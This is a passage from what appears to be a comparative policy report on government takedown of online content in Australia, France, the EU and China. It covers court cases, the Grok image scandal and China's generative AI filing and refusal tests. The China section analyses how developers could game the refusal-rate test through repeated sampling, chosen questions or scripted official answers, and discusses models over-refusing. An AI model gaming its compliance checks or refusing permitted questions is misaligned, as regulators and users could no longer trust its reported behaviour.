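The central dispute was whether Elston had intended serious harm. eSafety wanted the tribunal to judge this as an ordinary reader would, from the post, the linked article and Elston's profile, which would have made his later testimony about his motives irrelevant. The tribunal's deputy president, Damien O'Donovan, declined to take such an impressionistic view once the parties had produced more evidence. He thought the intention requirement kept the law from becoming "a broadly available censorship tool based on emotional responses".

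On July 1, 2025, O'Donovan set the notice aside. There was no evidence that Elston had meant the post to come to Cook's attention, and O'Donovan did not think an ordinary reasonable person would conclude that Elston probably intended to cause Cook serious harm. The post could be offensive without meeting that test, according to UTS (2025), a university commentary on the case.

eSafety told OUTinPerth that this was the first tribunal review of a post it had judged to be adult abuse, and that it welcomed the guidance. Its list of legal proceedings from February 2026 shows no appeal.

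The tribunal examined the evidence much more closely than the Turkish judges usually do, but it took more than 15 months to reverse an order that X had 24 hours to obey. The test is also poorly suited to some real abuse. Hundreds of people can make someone's life miserable with posts that are each fairly mild. O'Donovan accepted that trying to start such a pile-on could be evidence of intention, but somebody who joins in without thinking might not intend anything in particular.

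### Celine Baumgarten and the 73-minute block

On May 29, 2024, Celine Baumgarten posted on X about a "queer club" at a Melbourne primary school. The person who ran the club complained that the post had made their name, workplace and social media accounts public and put them at risk. X received this complaint directly and left the post up. At 6:05 pm on June 3, an eSafety officer submitted an alert through X's portal for legal requests, and X blocked the post in Australia at 7:18 pm. Baumgarten had also published the post on Instagram, which kept it up.

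The officer had already concluded that the post did not meet the legal test for adult abuse. The Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten* (2026) reproduces evidence from another eSafety official, who agreed that staff wanted the post removed, that they knew they could not compel its removal, and that they hoped the alert would achieve it.

Baumgarten applied for a review. eSafety replied that there was nothing to review, because the alert had only asked X to consider its own policies. The alert mostly discussed those policies, but it began by describing the Commissioner's responsibility for the "rapid removal" of abuse, and the information submitted with it cited the Online Safety Act as the legal basis.

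In February 2025 the tribunal held that the alert was a removal notice because X had reasonably understood it as an order, even though the officer never meant to issue a notice and lacked the authority to do so. The tribunal's president, Justice Emilios Kyrou, pointed out that eSafety's argument would let authors challenge the regulator when it acted within its powers but not when it exceeded them. The tribunal set the decision aside, which eSafety accepted it had to do if the alert counted as a notice.

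The Full Federal Court unanimously dismissed eSafety's appeal on February 18, 2026, and the case is now closed. The court decided that the tribunal was entitled to review the alert. Two of the three judges left open whether eSafety may send informal requests at all, while Justice Horan was inclined to think it may, provided they have no immediate legal consequences. Sarah Henderson, the opposition's communications spokeswoman, overstated the ruling when she announced in *Albanese Government must investigate misuse of eSafety Commissioner's powers* that the court had found the regulator acting outside its powers.

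The ruling is therefore narrower than *Bantam Books* in America. A clearly worded request might still escape review, even if the company obeys it for fear of annoying its regulator. AUSPUBLAW's *The Government is not the same as us* argues for a broader principle, that officials should answer for using their authority. Its example is an official who tells people to stop smoking. Many more people will obey the official than would obey a stranger, whether or not any law bans smoking there.

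Even so, the case had a large practical effect. eSafety rewrote its template to say that companies do not have to do anything, and made more use of formal notifications where posts met the legal test. Informal requests fell from 219 in a year to five in six months, and formal notifications did not rise nearly enough to replace them. The total of all notices, notifications and requests was 269 in 2024–25 and 69 in the next six months, roughly half the earlier annual rate. South Korea's courts could have curbed the corrective request in a similar way in 2012, but they upheld it.

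### The regulator's defence

eSafety describes its complaint schemes as a safety net for people whom platforms have failed. An informal request, in its view, is quicker for the victim and less of a burden for the company than a formal order. The Act requires eSafety to publish how many it makes each year, which is more than Turkey's regulator does for its blocks.

The Baumgarten complaint shows why officials find these requests attractive. A post may put a named person at real risk even when no one can prove that its author intended serious harm. X had ignored the complaint for three days, and its own rules prohibit inciting harassment. The regulator was in effect acting as the complainant's advocate, a role one of its officials openly claimed. But an advocate can normally only persuade, and X knew that the regulator could also issue orders backed by penalties.

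Disputes are much rarer where the category is narrow. eSafety's list of proceedings includes no challenge by a platform or author to a removal notice about child abuse material or an intimate image. The only intimate-image case listed is a civil enforcement case that eSafety itself brought. As with Korea's illegal casinos, the absence of appeals is weak evidence of a low error rate. A better reason to trust these decisions is that an official can usually tell from the image, and from the complaint of the person in it, whether it belongs in the category. For adult abuse, the official has to infer what a stranger intended.

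The Wakeley case is a partial exception because it involved terrorist material. The court dispute was mostly about how far the order reached, but whether the footage belonged in the category remained unsettled.

In March 2026, Senator Fatima Payman introduced a private bill to lower the threshold for adult abuse. A lower threshold would help more people in the position of Cook or the Melbourne teacher, but it would also require officials to make more decisions of the kind the tribunal reversed.

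### Rules for AI services

The Act gives companies a large part in writing the rules for their own services. Industry associations draft a code for each part of the industry. eSafety registers the code if its protections are good enough, and can write a binding standard itself if they are not. Two sets of these rules cover AI.

The "unlawful material" codes and standards require companies to detect, remove and deter material such as child sexual abuse, whether a person or an AI made it. They cover generating the material as well as distributing it. The "age-restricted material" codes, which have covered companion chatbots since March 2026, require services to keep sexual content and material encouraging self-harm away from children. Companion chatbots are designed to act as a friend or romantic partner, so an age check or filter may affect much of what they normally do.

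No official has to test a model before release. Companies assess their own risks, and eSafety can question them by sending either a reporting notice, which is backed by penalties, or an information request, which gives a company 30 days to answer. A company that ignores an information request risks a public "statement of non-compliance" but no fine, according to eSafety's *Log 207 Document Set* (2026). In March 2026 eSafety published a report on how four companion services protect children.

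This sort of supervision depends on companies answering fully and on time. In May 2026, the Federal Court ordered X to pay A$650,000 for its incomplete answers to a February 2023 notice about child abuse material. The order came more than three years after the notice, long enough for a chatbot to go through several generations.

The maximum penalty for breaching a standard is much higher, at A$49.5 million (about $33 million). When the standards took full effect in June 2025, eSafety (2025) warned the makers and hosts of "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, that they could be fined up to this amount. Schoolchildren had reportedly been selling such images. That November, a company behind several popular nudify services withdrew them from Australia after a formal warning.

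These rules are worded narrowly, which makes them fairly safe for lawful speech but also left a large gap. eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026) explains that the unlawful-material rules cover sexual images of children but not of adults, and that the age-restricted codes only stop children from seeing explicit images. When X users had Grok undress women in photographs, eSafety could order the removal of a particular image, but it couldn't use the codes to make X stop Grok from producing more images of adults. eSafety had an investigation open at the time but did not name the service. The communications minister, Anika Wells, later cited her intervention over Grok as an example of how ministers can make rules that parliament may overturn, according to The Nightly's *Social media laws*.

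X also won a case about which rules apply to it. It had helped write the code for social media, but eSafety wanted it to also follow the regulator's own, stricter standard for messaging services, because X users can message one another. In August 2026, Justice Elizabeth Raper held that a service belongs in only one category. She reasoned that eSafety could otherwise bypass the process in which industry helps write the rules. Information Age's *X wins lawsuit against Australia's eSafety Commissioner* reports that the standard remains valid for other companies. The same problem of choosing a category could arise with AI, since Grok is a chatbot inside a social network and also makes images.

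### The duty of care

On November 25, 2026, parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which in a year will replace the codes with a general duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Reuters' *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). The duty covers AI chatbots. The planned maximum penalty was A$109 million, but the Greens, whose votes the government needed in the Senate, had it raised to 5% of a company's global revenue, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The four complaint schemes remain.

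Some new powers have already taken effect. eSafety can now act against apps and websites used or designed mainly to make fake nudes (Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*). Under the September draft, the Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), app stores and search engines that received a notice had 24 hours to remove the app or its links, and the tribunal could review the notice. The draft also cut the time a victim of bullying or abuse must wait after complaining to a platform, from 48 hours to 24.

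A rule about an app's main purpose is easy to apply to a site that does nothing but digitally undress people. It would probably miss Grok, because most people use Grok for other things. The general duty of care could cover Grok, but it requires much harder judgments. One amendment obliges services to protect children from chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. The concern is reasonable, but a filter that checks one answer at a time can't easily detect dependence that develops over weeks. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that the amendment doesn't ban children from using chatbots. A cautious company may still exclude them, or have its model refuse every affectionate conversation.

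The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the law "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if he wins the 2028 election. The American ambassador, David Brat, objected that the law's vaguely defined harms and enormous penalties will lead platforms to censor lawful speech. eSafety rejected the warning about free speech, arguing that internet companies make their money from engagement (iTnews' *eSafety rejects warning of internet bill chilling free speech*).

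The engagement argument is good for a popular feature or an entire chatbot, but much weaker for an individual post or answer, especially now that fines can be a share of the company's worldwide revenue.

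## France and the European Union: administrative orders under an independent overseer

A November 2014 law lets French police order websites to remove terrorist and child sexual abuse material without asking a judge first. An overseer outside the police, whom the law calls a "qualified person", receives every order and can challenge it in court on an author's behalf. In Australia, Chris Elston and Celine Baumgarten had to bring their own cases against the regulator.

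### What the overseer sees

The orders come from the Anti-Cybercrime Office (OFAC), a unit of the judicial police. OFAC's own officers find about 90% of the material, and the public and associations report the rest. OFAC first sends the site's publisher or host what the statute calls a request to remove the material. If it is still up after 24 hours, OFAC can order internet providers to block the site. It can also have search engines drop the address.

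The overseer checks whether the material falls into one of the legal categories. If it doesn't, the overseer recommends that the police withdraw the order, and can go to an administrative court if they refuse. The first overseer, Alexandre Linden, a member of the data protection authority CNIL, examined 25,474 requests between March 2018 and February 2019, according to Actu-Juridique (2019). In 2022 the role moved to the media regulator, Arcom, and Laurence Pécaut-Rivolier, a judge at France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, took over. The table uses counts from *Rapport d’activité de la personnalité qualifiée 2024*, by Pécaut-Rivolier and her deputy, Rapone.

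| Year | Terrorist material | Child abuse material | Removal orders checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 437 | 152 | 589 |
| 2016 | 2,189 | 372 | 2,561 |
| 2017 | 32,739 | 2,371 | 35,110 |
| 2018 | 10,091 | 7,923 | 18,014 |
| 2019 | 4,332 | 7,425 | 11,757 |
| 2020 | 3,645 | 46,803 | 50,448 |
| 2021 | 14,888 | 118,407 | 133,295 |
| 2022 | 15,177 | 67,577 | 82,754 |
| 2023 | 22,924 | 95,236 | 118,160 |
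| 2024 | 6,191 | 80,863 | 87,054 |

France issued about 1,280 orders per million people in 2024, slightly more than South Korea's commission did in 2012, although supporters of the French system often mention its low volumes. The two countries' orders differed in the material they covered. Child abuse accounted for 93% of the French orders, and the terrorist category, where mistakes about political speech are most likely, accounted for about 90 per million people.

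The overseer and her deputy held 40 viewing sessions in 2024, or one for every 2,200 items or so. Sessions are limited to three hours, so each item got at most about five seconds on average. Many items need no longer, because the same videos reappear on many sites, and the overseers have asked for software that would recognise material they have already checked. But some child abuse cases are hard to judge, such as drawings or pictures of people close to adulthood. Terrorist material usually has to be read in context, so a sympathetic comment under a news story, for example, takes more than five seconds to judge.

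In 2024 the overseers did not recommend withdrawing any orders. The police may have made almost no mistakes, or the checks may have been too quick to catch them. The overseers also say that OFAC increasingly consults them about doubtful material before sending an order, which could explain the result. Early consultation is probably better for authors than any appeal, since the post never comes down, but it also means that outsiders cannot count the bad orders it prevents.

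Their last open dispute began on October 23, 2023, when OFAC told an online shop to remove pictures of T-shirts, hoodies, caps and mugs printed with "Action Directe", the name of a defunct far-left armed group. The shop had added no comment to the pictures. The overseer thought the order was a disproportionate restriction on free expression and recommended withdrawing it. The interior ministry did not withdraw it, so she went to court in February 2024. The case was still pending more than a year later.

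Arcom is legally independent of the government, but a French Senate report found that Arcom's independence and impartiality could be better guaranteed, and that people from the public sector dominate its governance.

### The Indymedia posts

The best test of the system so far involved four posts claiming responsibility for arson attacks, which the activist news sites Indymedia Nantes and Indymedia Grenoble carried in autumn 2017. The attacks targeted gendarmerie vehicles in Limoges and Grenoble, municipal police vehicles in Clermont-Ferrand, and private cars parked at a gendarmerie in Meylan. The writers expressed solidarity with the defendants in a Paris trial over an attack on a police car. The Meylan writer wanted to hurt gendarmes as well as damage their equipment.

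The police ordered all four posts removed for inciting or praising terrorism, and asked search engines to delist two of them. Linden recommended that the police withdraw the orders, because burning the vehicles was a crime but not terrorism. The interior minister's chief of staff refused on February 8, 2018. Linden sued five days later.

The administrative court in Cergy-Pontoise annulled the orders on February 4, 2019 (Tribunal administratif de Cergy-Pontoise's *N° 1801344*). Under French law, a crime such as arson counts as terrorism only if it is part of an effort to seriously disturb public order through intimidation or terror. The judges accepted that the posts justified violence and encouraged more of it, but held that they did not praise terrorism because the fires did not meet this definition. The fires were a reaction to one trial, and nothing in the file showed that the arsonists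 had coordinated, belonged to a known terrorist organisation or frightened a substantial part of the population.

Linden had also pointed out that the police had never sent him evidence that the posts met the legal definition, although a decree required them to. The ministry did not dispute this.

Linden could challenge an order in court even if the site and the search engine did not, which removed an obstacle that had stopped most of the Korean commission's targets. A small activist site has little money for lawyers and good reasons to avoid police attention, and a search engine has no reason to fight over one address. Linden also held the police to the category of content that parliament had authorized them to act against. If the posts broke the ordinary law against inciting crimes, prosecutors could still have taken the people who wrote them to court.

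The remedy was much weaker. The judgment came more than 16 months after the first order, slightly longer than Elston waited in Australia. Linden had also asked the court to make the police tell Indymedia and the search engines that the orders were void, but the judges declined, so an author could win a case without hearing about it.

### Three rulings by the Constitutional Council

France's Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel) can strike down a law before it takes effect. Three of its rulings show how much power parliament may give officials over online speech.

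The first case concerned a 2009 law against music and film piracy. The law set up an authority, Hadopi, and would have let it cut off a household's internet access for two months to a year if someone had used the connection to infringe copyright. In *Decision no. 2009-580 DC of 10 June 2009*, the Constitutional Council held that freedom of expression now includes the freedom to go online. Parliament could not let an administrative body restrict that freedom for anyone in the country to protect copyright, "irrespective of the guarantees" that came with the penalty. The Council also objected that subscribers had to prove their innocence. Hadopi could still send warnings, and a second law left disconnection to the courts.

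The Avia law of 2020, named after the member of parliament who proposed it, had two main parts. The first cut the deadline for obeying a police order about terrorist or child abuse material from 24 hours to one, and set a penalty of up to a year in prison and a €250,000 fine for failing to comply. The second gave large platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly unlawful hateful or sexual content after any user reported it.

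The Council struck down both the one-hour orders and the 24-hour duty in *Décision n° 2020-801 DC du 18 juin 2020*. It objected to the orders because the police alone decided what was unlawful, even where the illegality was not obvious. An appeal did not suspend an order, and nobody could get a ruling from a judge within an hour. Under the 24-hour duty, the Council noted, platforms would have to check every complaint against a long list of offences, some of which depend on context, and could be fined for their first mistake. It concluded that the law could only encourage platforms to remove whatever users reported, lawful or not. Companies everywhere make the same calculation about over-removal, and the Council treated it as a reason to strike down a law before anyone had applied it.

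Two years later, parliament brought back the one-hour deadline for terrorist content, with the same maximum penalties, to carry out a new EU regulation. This time the Council approved it, in *Décision n° 2022-841 DC du 13 août 2022*.

The overseer's post already existed in 2020, and the Avia law amended the article that created it, so the overseer does not explain the change. An appeal still did not suspend an order under the 2022 law, so suspension does not explain it either. The most important new feature was a court that has to rule within 72 hours of an appeal by the host, the author or the overseer. The host has to preserve the content and can restore it if the order turns out to be unlawful. The law also relied on the EU's narrower definition of terrorist content, required the police to give detailed reasons, and excused hosts who could not comply because an order was plainly mistaken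 or incomplete. These additions help, but a good definition does little to protect an author unless somebody other than the police can apply it quickly. Ordinary administrative appeals take ten months on average, as senators noted when they debated the bill.

Because the one-hour rule came from EU law, the Council could review only the choices left to France, such as who issues the orders, how appeals work and what the penalties are. It might have judged an identical law of purely French origin more strictly.

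Hadopi does not fit the same explanation, because the Council said in 2009 that no guarantees would have been enough. Cutting off someone's internet connection stops all their speech online, whereas a removal order concerns one item. In October 2022, the Council also allowed officials enforcing consumer law to order search engines to delist sites whose content is manifestly unlawful (*Décision n° 2022-1016 QPC du 21 octobre 2022*).

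### One hour, anywhere in the EU

The EU's terrorist content regulation has applied since June 2022. Each member state names an authority that can give any host operating in the EU one hour to remove terrorist content or block access to it in every member state. The authority normally explains the procedure to a host at least 12 hours before sending its first order. The definition of terrorist content excludes material published for education, journalism, art or research, and controversial opinions in public debate.

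A police force in one country can therefore order the removal of a post hosted in another. As a check, it must send a copy of the order to the authority in the host's home country, which can review the order on its own initiative or at the request of the host or the author. The authority has 72 hours to decide whether the order seriously or manifestly violates the regulation or fundamental rights. If it finds such a violation, the order loses its legal effect. In France, the overseer carries out this review.

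The regulation also requires yearly reports from the authorities and from hosts that have acted against terrorist content. Member states issued 2,227 orders in 2024, almost three times the 761 issued in 2023. France issued 159 of them, all to hosts abroad. The hosts complied with all of them, three-quarters within an hour, and nobody appealed. No other country sent an order to a host in France that year, so the French overseer had no foreign orders to examine.

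Six civil-society groups, including the French digital rights organisation La Quadrature du Net, challenged the decree implementing the regulation in France. They argued that the one-hour deadline leaves no time to reach a judge and that the police are not independent. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected the challenge in June 2025 (*N° 478441*). It held that the danger of terrorist content justified the deadline, and that European law does not require the authority issuing the orders to be independent of the government. It also accepted that a court that misses the 72-hour deadline for ruling keeps the case, so the deadline does not guarantee a quick ruling.

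The strongest safeguards covered very few of the French orders. In 2024 OFAC sent 39 times as many orders to remove terrorist content under the older national law as under the EU regulation. Under the national law, the overseer had to make a recommendation, wait up to two months for an answer, and then sue in a court that had no deadline to rule. Pécaut-Rivolier and Rapone complained that this made their oversight less effective. Parliament has since extended the 72-hour procedure to orders under the national law, for child abuse in 2024 and for terrorism in 2025. On that timetable, the Indymedia case could have ended within a week.

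Parliament widened the categories at the same time. Since February 2025, police have been able to order the removal of images of torture, under a two-year experiment that carries no criminal penalties. Another law passed that spring added offers to sell drugs. These offers are usually easy to recognise, but torture is harder to identify because the criminal code does not define it, and the courts' definition depends on the severity of the suffering and the perpetrator's intent. The overseers doubt that anyone can judge this from a clip without an investigation. They support the new appeal procedures but insist that removal before any check must remain an exception.

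### Removals that leave no order

Even a perfect overseer can review only orders, and police can also send a platform a referral, which points out a post and asks the company to consider it under its own terms of service. If the company deletes the post, it has made a private decision, so there is no order for a court to annul. The overseer receives no copy of the referral. Referrals have the same weakness as Korea's corrective requests, but they have no special statute like the one behind those requests.

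Referrals came before the one-hour law. In March 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, recommended that companies respond to them within an hour, according to the Assemblée nationale bill that led to the 2022 law. Companies had also become better at responding to referrals from national authorities and from a unit at the EU police agency Europol, according to the bill. In its court challenge, La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire complémentaire* (2023) objected that the regulation itself makes hosts "exposed" to terrorist content write provisions against it into their own terms. Two final removal orders within a year can be enough for an authority to classify a host as exposed. The host may then delete similar posts under its terms without an order from any authority.

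Companies also remove most of what private organisations report. In March 2025, Arcom named the association Point de Contact a "trusted flagger", a status under the EU's Digital Services Act that obliges platforms to give its notices priority. The association sent 29,640 notices that year, and companies removed 28,800 items, about 97% (Point de Contact's *Rapport de Transparence 2025*). Its four lawyers did not just pass on complaints; they found illegal content in fewer than half of the public's 122,317 reports. The high removal rate may mean that they choose well, but it measures only how readily platforms respond to a trusted flagger, not how many lawful posts disappear after police referrals.

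The Digital Services Act addresses part of the criticism by requiring platforms to give authors reasons for a removal, even one made under the platform's own terms, and to let them complain. Authors in Korea could rarely count on either. However, the complaint is against the platform, so the police never have to defend their view of the post. Sending the overseer a copy of every referral would fix much of this problem, but it would add to a workload that already leaves the overseer about five seconds per item.

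### Grok

French police can order X to remove a child abuse image made by its chatbot Grok, as they could if a person had made it. In 2024 the overseers saw few AI-generated images among the material they checked, although investigators knew that criminals were producing them. European authorities have used the Digital Services Act and French criminal law to try to change the chatbot itself.

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users had Grok undress people in photographs, which produced at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" their services create. In January 2026 the Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok, then opened an investigation into whether the company had met this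 duty. The investigation was still open in early December.

Turkey blocked individual Grok posts, whereas the Commission examines whether X looked for foreseeable harm and took reasonable steps against it. The Commission therefore does not need a list of forbidden answers, and X can choose its own filters or training methods. But X cannot be sure how much is enough, and it risks a fine of up to 6% of worldwide revenue if it does too little. The Commission has no equivalent of the French overseer. It investigates, decides and sets the fine itself, and the company can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court afterwards.

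X is already in court over a fine unrelated to Grok. In December 2025, after a two-year investigation, the Commission fined it €120 million for breaches that included misleading blue checkmarks. This was the first fine under the Act. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to fix the problems, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* reports, but X still wants the court to annul the fine. In September the U.S. Justice Department applied to support X's case. The Commission replied that it enforces its laws objectively and has plenty of evidence, according to Cook and Chan (2026) in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

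In France, the pressure on X began with its algorithm. Arcom reports that it looked for bias in X's recommendation system after complaints from members of parliament. Politicians have an interest in what such a system promotes, so an inquiry that starts with their complaints needs particularly good evidence. Paris prosecutors opened a criminal inquiry into the algorithm in July 2025. They later extended it to Grok's Holocaust denial, a crime in France when a person commits it, and to the sexual deepfakes. Police searched X's Paris offices in February 2026. By July, French judicial authorities had also reported Elon Musk, X's owner, to the American authorities, according to Lecourrier.vn's *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025*. It is less clear how close the inquiry is to a trial.

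A criminal case gives X a protection that OFAC's targets lack, because a court must find guilt before imposing a penalty. But criminal cases are poorly suited to regulating a model, because prosecutors have to show that a person or company is legally responsible for an answer nobody wrote, and a conviction would come long after the developer had replaced the model.

An EU ban on AI tools for making fake nudes took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce those it has, and doubts that regulators will handle contested harms if they cannot act effectively against child abuse images. There is a case for both new rules and enforcement. A ban on one kind of output leaves less to dispute than a duty to manage risk. But after more than ten months, the Commission had not reached a decision under existing rules in a case where hardly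 anybody defends the images. It would presumably move even more slowly against a chatbot's answers about politics, though that may not be bad.

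## China: from deleting posts to testing models before release

In China, a company usually has to file a chatbot with the government before offering it to the public, and the preparation includes testing which questions the chatbot answers and which it refuses. European authorities, by contrast, began investigating Grok after users had made thousands of illegal images with it.

The filings go to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, which also oversees how platforms delete posts. The CAC is both a government agency and a Communist Party office, and its website carries both names, so even on paper it isn't independent of the people its decisions protect.

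### Platforms have to find the limits themselves

Chinese law makes platforms responsible for finding most forbidden content themselves, though officials also send them instructions. In India, a police officer who wants a post removed has to give the platform the post's web address. Under China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017, a company that discovers prohibited information from its users must delete it, stop it from spreading, keep a record and report it. The CAC's content rules of 2020 also require platforms to guard against "unhealthy" information, even though it isn't illegal. This category includes improper comments on natural disasters and major accidents, but the rules don't explain what makes a comment improper.

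The state sets the political limits, and private companies turn them into working rules for their own products (Liu, Yu and colleagues, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, 2026). The penalties push those companies towards deleting more. Between January and November 2021, regulators punished the social network Weibo 44 times over prohibited content, with fines totalling 14.3 million yuan (about $2.2 million). Regulators can also suspend a service or revoke its licence, while a company that deletes too much mainly risks annoying its users. When a company deletes a post, its author may have no official order to challenge, as with French police referrals.

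The CAC also runs enforcement campaigns. In July 2026 it announced that the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI applications had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million illegal items, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (July 2026). Relative to population, that is about as many items as South Korea's commission blocked in all of 2023. But the Chinese figure covers only one phase of one campaign, so the full number of deletions must be much larger. The totals don't separate political material from fraud and pornography.

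### Complaints stay up, calls to gather come down

The written rules are vague, so the best guide to the limits is which posts censors delete. The political scientists King, Pan and Roberts studied this in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013). They used software to download millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could delete them, then checked which were gone. They sorted the posts into 85 topics and compared the deleted ones with those still online.

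Censors were no more likely to delete posts attacking the state, its leaders and its policies than other posts, even when the attacks were vicious. They concentrated on posts about events that might bring people together, and deleted them whether they supported or opposed the government. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation set off panic buying in Zhejiang province. Censors deleted much of the discussion, although it had nothing to do with the government.

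The study could not rule out that deleted posts differed from the others in some unnoticed way, so the three researchers ran an experiment, published in 2014. They wrote their own posts, submitted them at random to sites across China and found the same pattern. They also set up their own Chinese social media site and bought censorship software, with customer support, from a local supplier. The software offered many ways to filter and review posts, which fits a system where the state cares about the result and leaves the method to companies.

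Liu and colleagues summarise the usual explanation, which is that a government that doesn't hold competitive elections can learn from complaints, for instance about a corrupt local official. But few people will join a protest unless they expect others to come, and they find that out from public posts. The original posts dated from 2011, so censors may tolerate less criticism now. The distinction between complaining and organising is still useful for examining chatbots. A model that follows it should hesitate to help organise even a pro-government rally, which general caution would not predict.

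### Article 4 and the duty to file

In 2023, the CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect that August. The first paragraph of Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". It forbids them to generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the country's image, encourages separatism, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or pornography. It also forbids false and harmful information. The other paragraphs deal with discrimination, intellectual property and fair competition, other people's rights, and the accuracy of answers.

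Article 4 therefore both bans content and requires a stance. Many governments would want parts of it, such as the ban on promoting terrorism. The ban on harming the country's image is much broader, and an accurate answer about a famine could violate it.

China's draft rules of April 2023 would have required everything a model generated to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. The final version requires companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy. A year later, India's IT ministry similarly dropped its demand that companies get permission to release unreliable models.

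The Interim Measures treat the company behind a chatbot as the producer of its answers, whereas a social network can at least point out that someone else wrote a post. A company that finds an illegal answer must stop the model from generating it, correct the model through measures such as further training, and report the matter. Criminal law also applies. According to Merits & Tree's January 2026 digest, a court that month heard the appeal in China's first case of an AI service provider sentenced over pornographic content.

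The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A service must go through a safety assessment and a filing if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", which in practice includes most general chatbots. This criterion makes fear of collective action part of the licensing test. The CAC had already used it for recommendation algorithms in 2022 and for deepfake tools in 2023, according to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026).

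A company with its own model files it, and the CAC publishes the result nationally. An app that calls a model somebody else has already filed only needs to register with a local CAC office. Either way, the app must display the model's name and number so users can see which model they are talking to.

Companies had completed 1,245 filings and 955 registrations for generative AI services by October 31, 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). There had been 748 filed services at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Companies completed 133 filings in September and October 2026, an average of more than two a day.

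At that pace, the system clearly isn't keeping chatbots off the market. China had 602 million users of generative AI by December 2025 (Cao, 2026, *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users*). But the CAC's notice counts only companies that succeeded. It doesn't show how many failed, or how long the successful ones waited and what they had to change. A court applying *Freedman* would ask those questions about any system that requires approval before publication.

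### How a model passes

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025, sets out the details of the test. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry helped draft it. Companies use it to assess themselves, and regulators and outside testers can use it to check them.

The standard divides Article 4 into 31 risks. Eight concern socialist values and national security, nine discrimination, five commercial violations and seven the rights of other people. The last two are that answers in sensitive uses, such as medical advice, may be badly inaccurate or useless. Many of these categories began as rules about posts. According to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the prohibitions in an earlier draft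 mostly matched the CAC's existing rules for online content, with more detail in places.

Each company builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it at least once a week. The library needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political and security risks and 100 for each type of discrimination. Those minimums add up to only 2,500, so the company chooses the other 7,500. It uses the keywords to filter training data and check what users type, and it has to suspend users who enter forbidden material too often.

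The company also writes three question banks and updates them monthly. The first has at least 2,000 questions that might draw out a forbidden answer. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the third has at least 500 that it should answer. Testers then sample from the banks and from the training data.

| What testers check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
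| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions by hand, 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The standard sets the same refusal thresholds as the February 2024 technical document that preceded it. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* reproduces that document in English.

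The limit in the last row protects against over-refusal, and the Indian and Australian rules have no equivalent. The questions a model should answer must cover subjects including China's political system, image, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse every question that mentions the Communist Party.

How reliably would the test catch a model that refuses too much? Suppose a model truly over-refuses 7% of the questions it ought to answer. In a sample of 300, testers would expect 21 refusals, but the model passes if there are 15 or fewer. If *X* is the number of refusals, the chance of this is

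P(*X* ≤ 15) = Σ C(300, *k*) × 0.07ᵏ × 0.93³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 0 to 15,

which comes to about 0.10. The model passes roughly one time in ten. A company that privately repeated the test with fresh samples would have a better than even chance of passing at least once in seven tries. Luck can also hurt a good model, since one that over-refuses only 4% of the time would fail about 15% of the time. Sampling 1,000 questions instead of 300 would cut the 7% model's chance of passing to below 1%, and the standard allows larger samples.

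Who writes the questions matters more than sampling error. If a company fills its question bank with questions about the height of Mount Tai and the career of a revolutionary hero, its model may pass easily while refusing a large share of what users ask about politics. The standard prescribes subjects and quantities but doesn't list any forbidden words or questions, so developers have to guess where the limits are, as Weibo does.

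By the same arithmetic, a model that wrongly answers 7% of the questions it should refuse also passes about one time in ten. The test sets the same threshold for both kinds of error, but a forbidden answer can circulate as a screenshot and lead the regulator to intervene, while an unnecessary refusal disappoints one user. A sensible developer would use up its 5% allowance of unnecessary refusals before risking forbidden answers.

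A model can also answer a question about Xinjiang with the government's own account. It has then not refused, and its answer contains none of the 31 risks. For a developer who has to meet both refusal thresholds, this is safer than having the model refuse or answer candidly.

It is uncertain how strictly anyone applies these requirements. The standard's test methods are formally only for reference, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced in an industry with such fierce competition and rapid releases. Researchers therefore have to test the models themselves to determine how the requirements affect them.

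### Petitions in Beijing and petitions abroad

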